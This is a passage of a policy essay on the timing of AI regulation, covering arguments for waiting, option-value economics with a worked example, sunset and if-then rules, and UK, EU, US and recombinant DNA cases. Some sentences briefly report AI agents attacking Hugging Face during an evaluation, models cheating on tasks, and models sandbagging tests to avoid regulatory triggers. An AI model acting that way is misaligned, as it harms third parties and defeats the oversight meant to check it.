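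Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball as writing in June 2026 that developers earn most from a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week that the government holds up a release makes it harder for them to recover their costs. Ball has an interest in the question because he had by then announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He made these remarks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so they cannot show whether the attack changed his mind.

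### Society may have time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to wait. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then reorganise their work around the products. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and other organisations whose mistakes can kill people are especially cautious about adopting new technology, and the law often requires them to be. If AI spreads like this, governments will have time to see problems and respond.

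Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who may build or hold powerful models. They argue that restrictions are hard to enforce and leave the technology in the hands of a few companies, so that one company's failure affects everyone. But they want governments to gather evidence and reduce uncertainty, so their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mainly about restriction and much less about reporting.

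Critics pointed to how quickly people had taken up chatbots. In later replies, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. They also argued that user counts overstate how far AI has spread, because someone who opens a chatbot once a week counts as much as someone who has rebuilt a business around it. This is a fair answer for harms that depend on use, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice.

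Slow adoption is a less convincing reason to wait when the risk is loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer having to adopt anything. If developers hand over more of their research to AI, its most consequential use could be inside a few companies where none of the usual causes of slow adoption apply.

Slow adoption can also weaken resilience. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that finding software flaws with AI protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. A hospital that is slow to buy AI tools may also be slow to install a patch, while an attacker can start using a new model at once. Resilience therefore requires early spending, even if a government can wait to restrict AI.

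### Early rules may favour incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often ends up serving the companies it regulates. A few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little to lose. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) adds that this kind of capture can happen without corruption, simply because officials know less than the companies and rely on their expertise.

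The problem is likely to be worst when a technology is new, because hardly anyone outside the leading companies understands it. Those companies may suggest requiring the safety practices they already follow, and officials may have no way to tell whether the suggestion is good. If complying cost $5 million a year, a company that spends billions would barely notice, but a start-up with $10 million could not survive.

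Lawmakers can largely protect start-ups by exempting small developers, for example with a high compute threshold or a spending threshold. It is harder to prevent large companies from shaping the rules that apply to them. Waiting doesn't necessarily help, because these companies can also lobby for having no rules, and they may be richer by the time the government acts. In the 2026 US elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, technology investors backed one political network that wanted light federal regulation, while Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei were among the backers of another that wanted stricter rules. Waiting reduces the risk of capture only if the government uses the time to hire people who can judge the companies' claims.

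### Rules may slow a country in a race

Politicians often defend light regulation by pointing to foreign competition. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI and Google have made similar arguments, and OpenAI explicitly mentioned China. If a rival country builds the most powerful AI first, it may gain a military and economic advantage that no domestic safety law could offset.

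In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) rejects three claims that would all have to be true to justify removing safety rules to gain a lead in AI. The first is that a country can turn a short burst of speed into a lasting lead. The second is that the rules slow its companies enough to matter. The third is that the country gains more security by leading than it loses by releasing powerful systems with little oversight.

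Abiri's best evidence is that the US lead over China has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best US model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese model in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the change to cheaper methods, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with a training run that reportedly cost $6 million, although developing the model probably cost far more in total.

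These figures end in early 2025, so they cannot show how large the gap is now. On other tests, the gap may have narrowed partly because both countries' models were approaching the maximum score, which leaves little room for a difference. A delay of a few months is enough to lose a lead of a few months, as a supporter of the race could point out. But if followers catch up that quickly, the country that falls behind can catch up too, so neither position lasts long.

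The exception would be a leading system that could greatly speed up the development of its successor, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. The race argument is strongest in this case, but so is the argument for oversight, because developers would have the least time to check each system before using it to build the next.

Abiri's claim that rules need not slow innovation is less well supported. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where reviewers have generally found small effects on competitiveness. Those findings may not apply to AI. European data-protection law, for example, has had measurable costs for businesses. The effect also depends on the rule. An incident report takes a few days of staff time, while a six-month approval process could take up most of the time that a developer's model is the best available.

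The race argument also wrongly assumes that the rival is not regulating. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require AI companies to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments. However, Abiri reports that the authorities dropped a plan to license every service, and that scholars link such leniency partly to competition with the United States. The two governments therefore appear to respond to each other. Each may loosen its rules for fear that the other will, leaving both less safe than if they had kept them. Abiri calls this mutually assured deregulation.

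The race argument has a further difficulty as a reason for waiting, because evidence of danger would not end the wait. Ball would stop waiting once the danger was clear, but a government that waits because of a race will still have rivals then. It can stop only when it has a secure lead or an agreement with them.

### A premature campaign can use up goodwill

In December 2024, Anton Leicht, a German policy researcher, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that AI safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too soon, though he accepted that strong evidence supported the risks of advanced AI. To win support for strict measures, advocates had to describe frightening scenarios, and politicians remembered the scenarios but not the qualifications. When later evidence suggested that current models gave only limited help with biological weapons, advocates who had stressed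 that danger lost credibility. Rules against future harms also create paperwork immediately, while any benefit comes later and is hard to see.

Campaigns also create opponents. Leicht expected the coalition that had fought SB 1047 to be more effective next time, because its members now knew one another and had practised their arguments. He thought advocates should have focused on building and protecting government testing institutes, which attract much less opposition and would have credibility when the danger became clearer. He acknowledged that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller harms as warnings.

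The US elections of November 2026 are a partial test. The opposition was indeed better organised. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future, a network that favours light regulation, spent at least $54 million. This included $8 million towards defeating Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. The network's opponents had spent $15 million supporting Bores.

But the early campaigns do not seem to have ruined the cause or their leaders' careers. Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, went on to write another major California AI law and won a seat in Congress. Manny Rutinel, who designed Colorado's law, also won a seat in Congress. Of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, the network favouring stricter rules, 10 were elected. Leading the Future had a higher success rate, with 41 of 48 elected, but many of its candidates were in safe seats.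 In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Democrats won widely that year, and in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres. Voters had also seen a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The elections fit fairly well with Leicht's prediction that moderate harms would raise public concern without help from advocates, so the safety campaigns of 2023 and 2024 should not be credited with this mood. The elections do not show whether advocates would have won more by starting later.

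Public support has also not yet led to legislation. A federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and must survive any presidential veto, so a determined minority can block it. Leicht claimed that early campaigns had done little to improve the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028, which remains an open question. His advice to build institutions first has held up better, and the United Kingdom came close to following it.

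### The United Kingdom's deferred law

In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate advanced AI, and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, with £100 million of funding to test models. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace what followed. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and won the election of July 2024. It repeated the aim in softer terms in its first legislative programme. By January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, was promising to test AI long before regulating it.

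Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article from March 2026, reports that ministers were expected to have a draft of the bill ready at the end of 2024 and to begin a consultation in late 2025, but did neither. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. It had also promised faster economic growth and hoped that AI would make public services cheaper. These motives have little to do with scientific uncertainty, so more evidence about AI would not necessarily have ended the delay.

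Britain learned a good deal while it waited. The institute hired experts from leading AI companies and gained early access to their models. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that no other country outside the United States could examine almost every advanced model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The institute has also studied how models cheat by breaking a task's rules, and its research suggests that this cheating could become harder to detect as models improve. Britain also avoided writing a compute threshold into law in 2024, just as reasoning models were making one less useful.

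It is less clear that the institute needed the delay to learn this. Some experts think that companies would cooperate less with an institute that could punish them, but the government could have met that concern by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator. Britain also has not yet gained the main benefit Ball expects from waiting, a better law based on the evidence.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's protections, which made it clearer what the government had given up by waiting. The government has no general legal power to examine a model before release, make developers report incidents or stop them deploying a dangerous system. No law ensures independent checks on companies' safety claims or controls how developers use models internally before release. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation for access, and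 it cannot make a company act if they disagree about whether a model is safe.

A law passed in 2025 would not have closed all these gaps. Most of the leading models come from abroad, and no British law could recall a Chinese model whose weights are already public. Ritchie and colleagues warn that companies might leave Britain if its rules were too demanding, because its market is much smaller than the EU's. A British law would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have given the government a right to information about such incidents, which Britain now has to request.

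The government has begun to seek some of these powers indirectly. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 it added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That month, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Narayan had said that ministers would legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public adequately, but that test lets ministers decide what is adequate.

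On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that international principles should come before a British AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20 will agree on common safeguards at a summit in November 2027, more than three years after Labour's original promise. His government has set no date for a domestic bill, though Burnham conceded that AI was moving so fast that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

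## How can a government act early and still correct its mistakes?

A government that acts too early or too late does much less harm if someone can undo the mistake. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly about forests and pollution, and lawyers have several ways to write rules that are easy to change.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that someone could develop but never restore. Preserving it is worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, because the owner may learn more about its value and can still develop it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who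 replace uncertain values with their averages will take the irreversible step too often.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, whose title is economists' usual name for this idea, gives a numerical example. The owner of a forest can preserve it or clear it for farming. Preserving it for two periods yields 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for one period and then farming yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one, instead of the 60 that comes from committing today to preserve the forest for ever. In this example, clearing the forest at once is better than committing to preserve it for ever, but waiting is better than both.

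Waiting has this extra value only if it produces information. The OECD points out that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can reduce the ignorance. A minister who postpones an AI law without funding research on the risk should therefore expect little from the delay.

People on both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value, because they disagree about which step is irreversible. Those who fear a catastrophe want to keep the option of avoiding it, and those who fear bad regulation want to avoid a law that nobody will repeal. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". In his example, a policy that costs $2 billion would end emissions of a pollutant that does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal odds. An ordinary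 calculation puts the net benefit of acting now at $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years is worth $87 million more, because the government may then never have to spend the $2 billion.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse this answer. If the pollutant breaks down half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million. If the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it, acting now is better by $98 million. But if it can recover less than 62.5%, it would never want to repeal the policy, so the right to repeal it is worth nothing. This is a reason to prefer AI rules whose costs recur each year, such as reporting, over rules that make companies rebuild their data centres, because repeal cannot return money companies have already spent.

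Economists disagree about how far the 1974 results extend to choices of degree, such as how strict to make a rule. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most have recognised but fails when people are very reluctant to consume less in one period for more in another.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a rule for a new technology. The figures below are invented and serve only as an illustration.

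| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the technology is dangerous | 0.05 |
| H | Harm if it is dangerous and no rule is in force in time | 1,000 |
| q | Probability that a warning comes in time | 0.6 |
| c₁ | Cost of a rule now | 10 |
| c₂ | Cost of the rule later, if the danger is real | 20 |
| s | Probability that an early rule survives even though the technology is safe | 0.5 |
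| L | Loss if it survives | 30 |

Assume that a rule in force in time prevents the harm. If the government waits and the technology is dangerous, it either gets no warning and suffers the harm, or gets one and pays for the rule. The expected cost of waiting is:

p[(1 − q)H + q·c₂] = 0.05 × (400 + 12) = 20.6

If it acts at once, it pays c₁ for certain, pays c₂ if the danger is real, and may be left with a useless rule if the technology is safe:

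c₁ + p·c₂ + (1 − p)·s·L = 10 + 1 + 14.25 = 25.25

Waiting costs less than acting, but more than half the cost of acting comes from the chance that a useless rule survives. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, might cut that chance from 0.5 to 0.1, and acting would then cost 13.85. If the government instead spent 2 on monitoring that raises q to 0.8 and then waited, the cost would be 12.8.

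| Policy | Expected cost if p = 0.05 | Expected cost if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20.6 | 82.4 |
| Act now | 25.25 | 26 |
| Act now, with a sunset clause | 13.85 | 16.4 |
| Pay for monitoring, then wait | 12.8 | 45.2 |

When the danger is more likely, monitoring is no longer enough, because the harm still occurs without warning one time in five, and that possibility accounts for 40 of the 45.2. An official who puts the danger at 2% should choose monitoring, and one who puts it at 8% should choose the rule with a sunset clause. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to settle which official is right, but both would do better with their preferred option than by simply waiting or passing a permanent rule.

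The example leaves out several things. Rules can fail, and this hurts early action most. If the rule prevented the harm only seven times in ten, a permanent early rule would cost 40.25 and waiting would cost 29.6. Warnings can be false, so a government that monitors may still adopt a rule it doesn't need. The later rule may also cost more than the example assumes, because an industry that has grown in the meantime has more to lose and more money to fight it. The example also includes only one government, but real governments have to consider what other countries will do.

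The OECD reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Option value also matters less here than the size of the danger, so a government still needs to estimate the danger even if it designs a rule well. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.2 adds about 62 to the cost of waiting, far more than a sunset clause or monitoring saves when p is 0.05.

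### Adopting a technology by degrees

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the government a wider choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread through every sector of the economy, but it may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to return to the old technology. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

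The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so more sectors can adopt the technology. In one illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology by then cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

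The faster the growth a technology brings, the more slowly it should spread, but only where the potential damage is large. Faster growth also increases the damage from a disaster, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits that will follow anyway. In sectors where the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A simpler remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others.

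Useless rules can survive in the worked example, but in their model the government lifts each restriction at the right moment, so only the technology can become permanent. This makes early restriction look better than it would under a real legislature. On the other hand, their government gets no separate warning. It learns of the danger when the disaster happens, or slowly becomes more confident that the technology is safe when it doesn't.

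That confidence depends on people noticing when something goes wrong. With advanced AI, years without reported incidents are weaker evidence of safety if models behave differently when tested or developers don't disclose incidents. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely people use the technology, which they acknowledge may be wrong. If people learn mainly from use, there is a case for trying AI early in a few places where mistakes do little damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's figures of 40 and 60 years should not guide timetables, because they depend on inputs that nobody has measured for AI. Their reasoning about which sectors should adopt AI first is more useful.

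### Making a rule easier to undo

Legislators can make a useless rule less likely to survive by adding a sunset clause or a review clause. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to report on the rule by a set date, but the rule continues until someone changes it. The difference matters because legislatures often do nothing. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

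This means a sunset clause can also end a rule that people need, a risk the worked example ignores. When the danger is real, there is some chance that the legislature lets the rule lapse and the harm follows. If that chance is above about 23%, the sunset clause does more harm than good. For a legislature as divided as the US Congress, 23% is not a high estimate. A review clause may then be safer, particularly for a rule that imposes little burden, such as a duty to report incidents, because keeping it too long does little harm. A sunset clause makes more sense for a burdensome restriction, provided it expires late enough for useful evidence to arrive first.

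Laws can also let officials update a definition or threshold without passing a new law. AI laws need this because compute thresholds become outdated quickly as methods improve. Winter and Bullock give the example of California's SB 1047. DeepSeek's cheap training run made the bill's $100 million cost threshold look outdated within months. Amending the threshold would have required another bill, while a regulator could have changed it much sooner. Earlier versions of the bill had a definition that was easier to update. Legislators probably added the cost threshold because a limit that was hard to change would reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

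Powers to update rules also have limits. Under the EU AI Act, officials can change much of the definition of a model with systemic risk, but they cannot decide to regulate companies instead of models, because legislators wrote the focus on models into the law. That focus has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one. Giving officials more freedom would help, but it would also move important decisions away from elected politicians, and companies could lobby the officials instead. Winter and Bullock accept some of these drawbacks and would limit them by narrowing the powers and keeping officials answerable to the legislature.

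### Getting warnings sooner and acting on them

A government is more likely to be warned in time if it requires developers to report to it. Winter and Bullock distinguish reporting duties, under which companies send information to an agency in confidence, from transparency duties, under which they publish it. Published information lets academics and journalists look for problems that officials miss. Confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Employees can also give warnings, but the law may not protect those who do. California's transparency law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect any AI employee who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law.

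A warning helps only if the government acts on it in time. Under an if-then commitment, a duty takes effect when something measurable happens. For example, a legislature could require a developer to store a model's weights under military-grade security if the model breaks into a specified set of test networks without human help. People who disagree about whether a model will ever do this can still agree on the rule, because sceptics expect it to impose almost no burden and those who are more worried expect it to apply when the security is needed.

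Someone still has to choose the test and the level that triggers the duty, and a badly chosen test can give false reassurance. If a model detects that it is being tested and performs worse than it could, the duty never takes effect. A developer might also train a model to score just below the level. A trigger should therefore rest on several kinds of evidence, including incidents outside the laboratory, and someone other than the developer should do the measuring. Developers have written commitments of this kind into their own safety policies, but they can change those policies.

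Emergency powers let the executive act without waiting for a law. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave them out of their proposals. They point to a dispute in which the US Department of War (the Defense Department) took or threatened action against the AI company Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation. In their view, the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Yet in a real emergency, a government might legitimately need to act quickly to cut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model. A short automatic expiry suits these powers well because they end if legislators do nothing.

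Regulatory sandboxes limit the damage while people learn. The regulator usually lets a few companies try a product under supervision, sometimes with lighter rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, offer a theoretical reason for this approach. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result when a regulator doesn't know how a developer learns about its own technology. That policy is a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, which they compare to a sandbox. A sandbox for AI agents would have to control which other computers they can reach, as well as the number of customers, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

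### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, combine many of these devices into a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term and build up their ability to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. The essay, published in April 2026, rests on four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, someone may develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
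2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology so important to national security will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

A web preview by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. The strategy does not really depend on this assumption, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator.

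The measures include reporting and transparency duties, followed later by audits to check what companies report. Winter and Bullock also want whistleblower protection, secure ways for governments to share information, flexible definitions, government testing and better protection of model weights. They consider hiring the most important measure. Companies can pay many times a government salary, so they suggest reforming recruitment and creating a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but they think even that is far too little.

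The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock go too far when they argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on these measures because even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the cost. A measure's value depends on how much it improves the outcome as well as on how likely it is to help. In the worked example, raising the chance of a warning from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth 9.8 when p is 0.05, so a government should not pay 15 for it. More money also cannot quickly produce experienced AI researchers who want to work for a government. But current budgets are so small that governments could spend far more before reaching these limits.

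Critics often object that strategies like this suit the industry, a concern Bullock discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. Winter and Bullock do rule out measures that would significantly slow innovation, and the security standards they propose for developers would be voluntary. Companies have publicly supported several of the measures. The measures could still be good, and companies can have good reasons to prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one. Winter and Bullock also opposed the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which many in the industry wanted.

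The more serious difficulty is that avoiding restrictions can also close off options. Several of the losses Barnett describes, such as the spread of chips and the release of dangerous models' weights, could happen while a government is still hiring. A well-staffed agency would then understand the problem but be unable to do much about it. Governments that want to keep their options open therefore need to protect some technical options as well as build their own capacity, even though this may burden companies.

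Winter and Bullock also say little about when a government should use its new powers, only that it should act if regulation clearly becomes necessary to address an intolerable risk. In the magazine AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when that point has come, or that nobody will abuse the powers. Britain, for example, has one of the best testing institutes in the world, but its ministers still disagree about what would justify a law. If-then commitments could settle part of the question in advance. Winter and Bullock mention them as one way to make rules flexible, but propose no triggers of their own.

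Winter and Bullock answer the fear of abuse by pointing out that most of their measures give the government information and staff, which are harder to misuse than a power to shut companies down. They add that legislators should supervise the agencies. Their argument is convincing for a testing institute, but less so for future powers whose scope nobody has defined.

### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

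The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 with start dates spread over several years. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps select job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponement does not cover the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

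By then, the EU had learned mostly about its own administration. The technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and several member states had not appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to meet duties that nobody had explained in detail. This is a reasonable ground for delay, but it is not evidence that the uses were safer than legislators had thought in 2024.

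Politics also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission said there would be no pause, but proposed one that November. The standards had been late throughout, while pressure to make Europe more competitive with the United States and China had grown.

The Commission proposed a kind of if-then rule. The duties would start a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other help for companies were ready, with the two later dates as the latest possible start. The final law keeps only the two dates. This gives companies certainty, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards are ready early, and the EU will need another law to postpone the duties if the standards are late again.

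The Act's provisions for correcting mistakes were little help here. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses and must review it every year, but the start dates were in the law itself, so changing them required the full legislative procedure. That procedure took about eight months and finished six days before the duties would have begun. The rush would have been avoided if the original Act had made the start depend on the standards.

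Acemoglu and Lensman say their results support the EU's approach of setting stricter rules for riskier uses. In their model, however, the most dangerous sectors wait to adopt the technology, whereas the EU's postponement delays the safeguards and lets companies keep using AI in high-risk settings. The postponement corrected a real mistake in the EU's timetable, but it leaves the people affected by these systems with less protection in the meantime, although data-protection and discrimination law still apply.

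### The United States repeals Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report to the government. It set an initial compute threshold and required the Commerce Department to update that threshold regularly, which is one way to keep a rule current. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

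There is little sign that the government repealed the order because of anything it had learned. The Republican Party's platform promised the repeal in July 2024, before the Commerce Department had proposed its permanent reporting rule. According to Winter and Bullock, the companies that would have had to report did not object to the basic idea when the department consulted them, though some suggested changes. About five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Some conservatives objected on legal grounds because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant for national defence. The administration could have met that objection by asking Congress for a new legal basis, but the department abandoned the rule instead.

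An executive order is one of the easiest rules to undo, which is an advantage if the rule is useless. But this one gave the government information at very low cost, and a new president could end it just as easily. Trump's order on voluntary testing, issued 17 months after the repeal, looks more like a response to evidence, since models' cyber capabilities had grown considerably in the meantime. But it covers a narrower set of risks.

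The disclosure laws in California and New York replaced some of what the country had lost, though neither state can handle confidential reports as well as a federal agency could. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which its supporters later cut to five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium had a set end date, as a sunset clause requires, but even the five-year limit was too long to be useful, since it exceeds the time between ChatGPT's release and the attack on Hugging Face.

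## What happened when governments engaged early with earlier technologies?

Europe postponed its AI duties and the United States repealed its executive order, but neither was responding to much new evidence about AI. Evidence played a larger part in two older cases. In the 1970s, biologists and the US government restricted a new kind of genetic experiment, then loosened the restrictions as evidence came in. In the 1990s, the US government tried to build government access into encrypted telephones, and outside experts exposed the plan's faults before it was widely adopted.

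### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. They typically inserted a piece of foreign DNA into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes early fears that disease-causing bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics and that harmless microbes would acquire genes that cause cancer. The experiments needed only benchtop equipment, so a leak could happen in the middle of a city.

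In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments. The committee could not force anyone to comply. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, quotes Berg's later statement that university and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause. Berg was not a neutral witness, but Issues in Science and Technology also reports considerable support for the pause.

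About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. The organisers reported the outcome in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Most experiments should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment:

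| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | The new organism is unlikely to spread differently, cause much more disease or resist treatment | Restricted access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
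| Moderate risk | The organism could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure that keeps microbes in; host bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High risk | The organism could do severe harm | Air locks and showers; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested hosts |

They thought some experiments too dangerous even for the highest level of containment. Researchers were to put off work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or with genes for toxins, and were not to grow more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

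The host bacteria in the table were an important part of the plan. Biologists would breed strains that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that safety didn't depend only on walls and filters. Berg and colleagues thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they told researchers to test the strains rigorously first.

The organisers also planned for being wrong. They called their risk ratings interim, wanted the strictest standards at the start, and expected that later research might show that many of the hazards were less serious or less likely than they feared. They listed open questions, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive in the wild. Molecular biologists did not usually study such questions, so the organisers asked for joint research with specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

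In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on the recommendations for the researchers it funded. Over the next few years, experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in people and that adding foreign DNA did not readily make it dangerous. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

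The NIH could do this because the guidelines were conditions on its own grants. It had to consult before changing them but did not need a new statute. In the late 1970s, Congress considered writing rules for recombinant DNA into law but never did. Nuclear technology shows what might have happened if it had. After the Second World War, Congress gave the government a monopoly on fissionable materials, which effectively kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended the law in 1954.

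However, rules of this kind bind only people who want funding, so a private company could legally ignore the guidelines. Some cities also thought the guidelines were too weak. On the evening the NIH announced them, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week throughout the autumn, while the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular inspections that went beyond the federal requirements, and the city council adopted an ordinance in February 1977.

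Issues in Science and Technology credits this process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The city already had the universities, so it might have become one anyway. But the ordinance clearly did not drive the industry away.

The most common criticism of Asilomar is that scientists were judging their own field. Lawyers, journalists and officials attended, but almost all the participants were life scientists, who had an interest in resuming their research. That interest doesn't seem to have made them careless, since their precautions turned out to be stricter than necessary. But it may have narrowed their questions. They dealt with accidents and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings.

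Some of the ethical questions came back in the 1980s, when Britain's Warnock Committee considered embryo research. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Vermeer reports that the scientist broke Chinese regulations, that other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it, and that he received a three-year prison sentence. Scientists again called for a worldwide moratorium, but this time many leading researchers opposed it. The question of whether it is right for parents to choose their children's genes cannot be settled by experiment, unlike the question of whether a bacterium survives in the gut.

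### The Clipper chip

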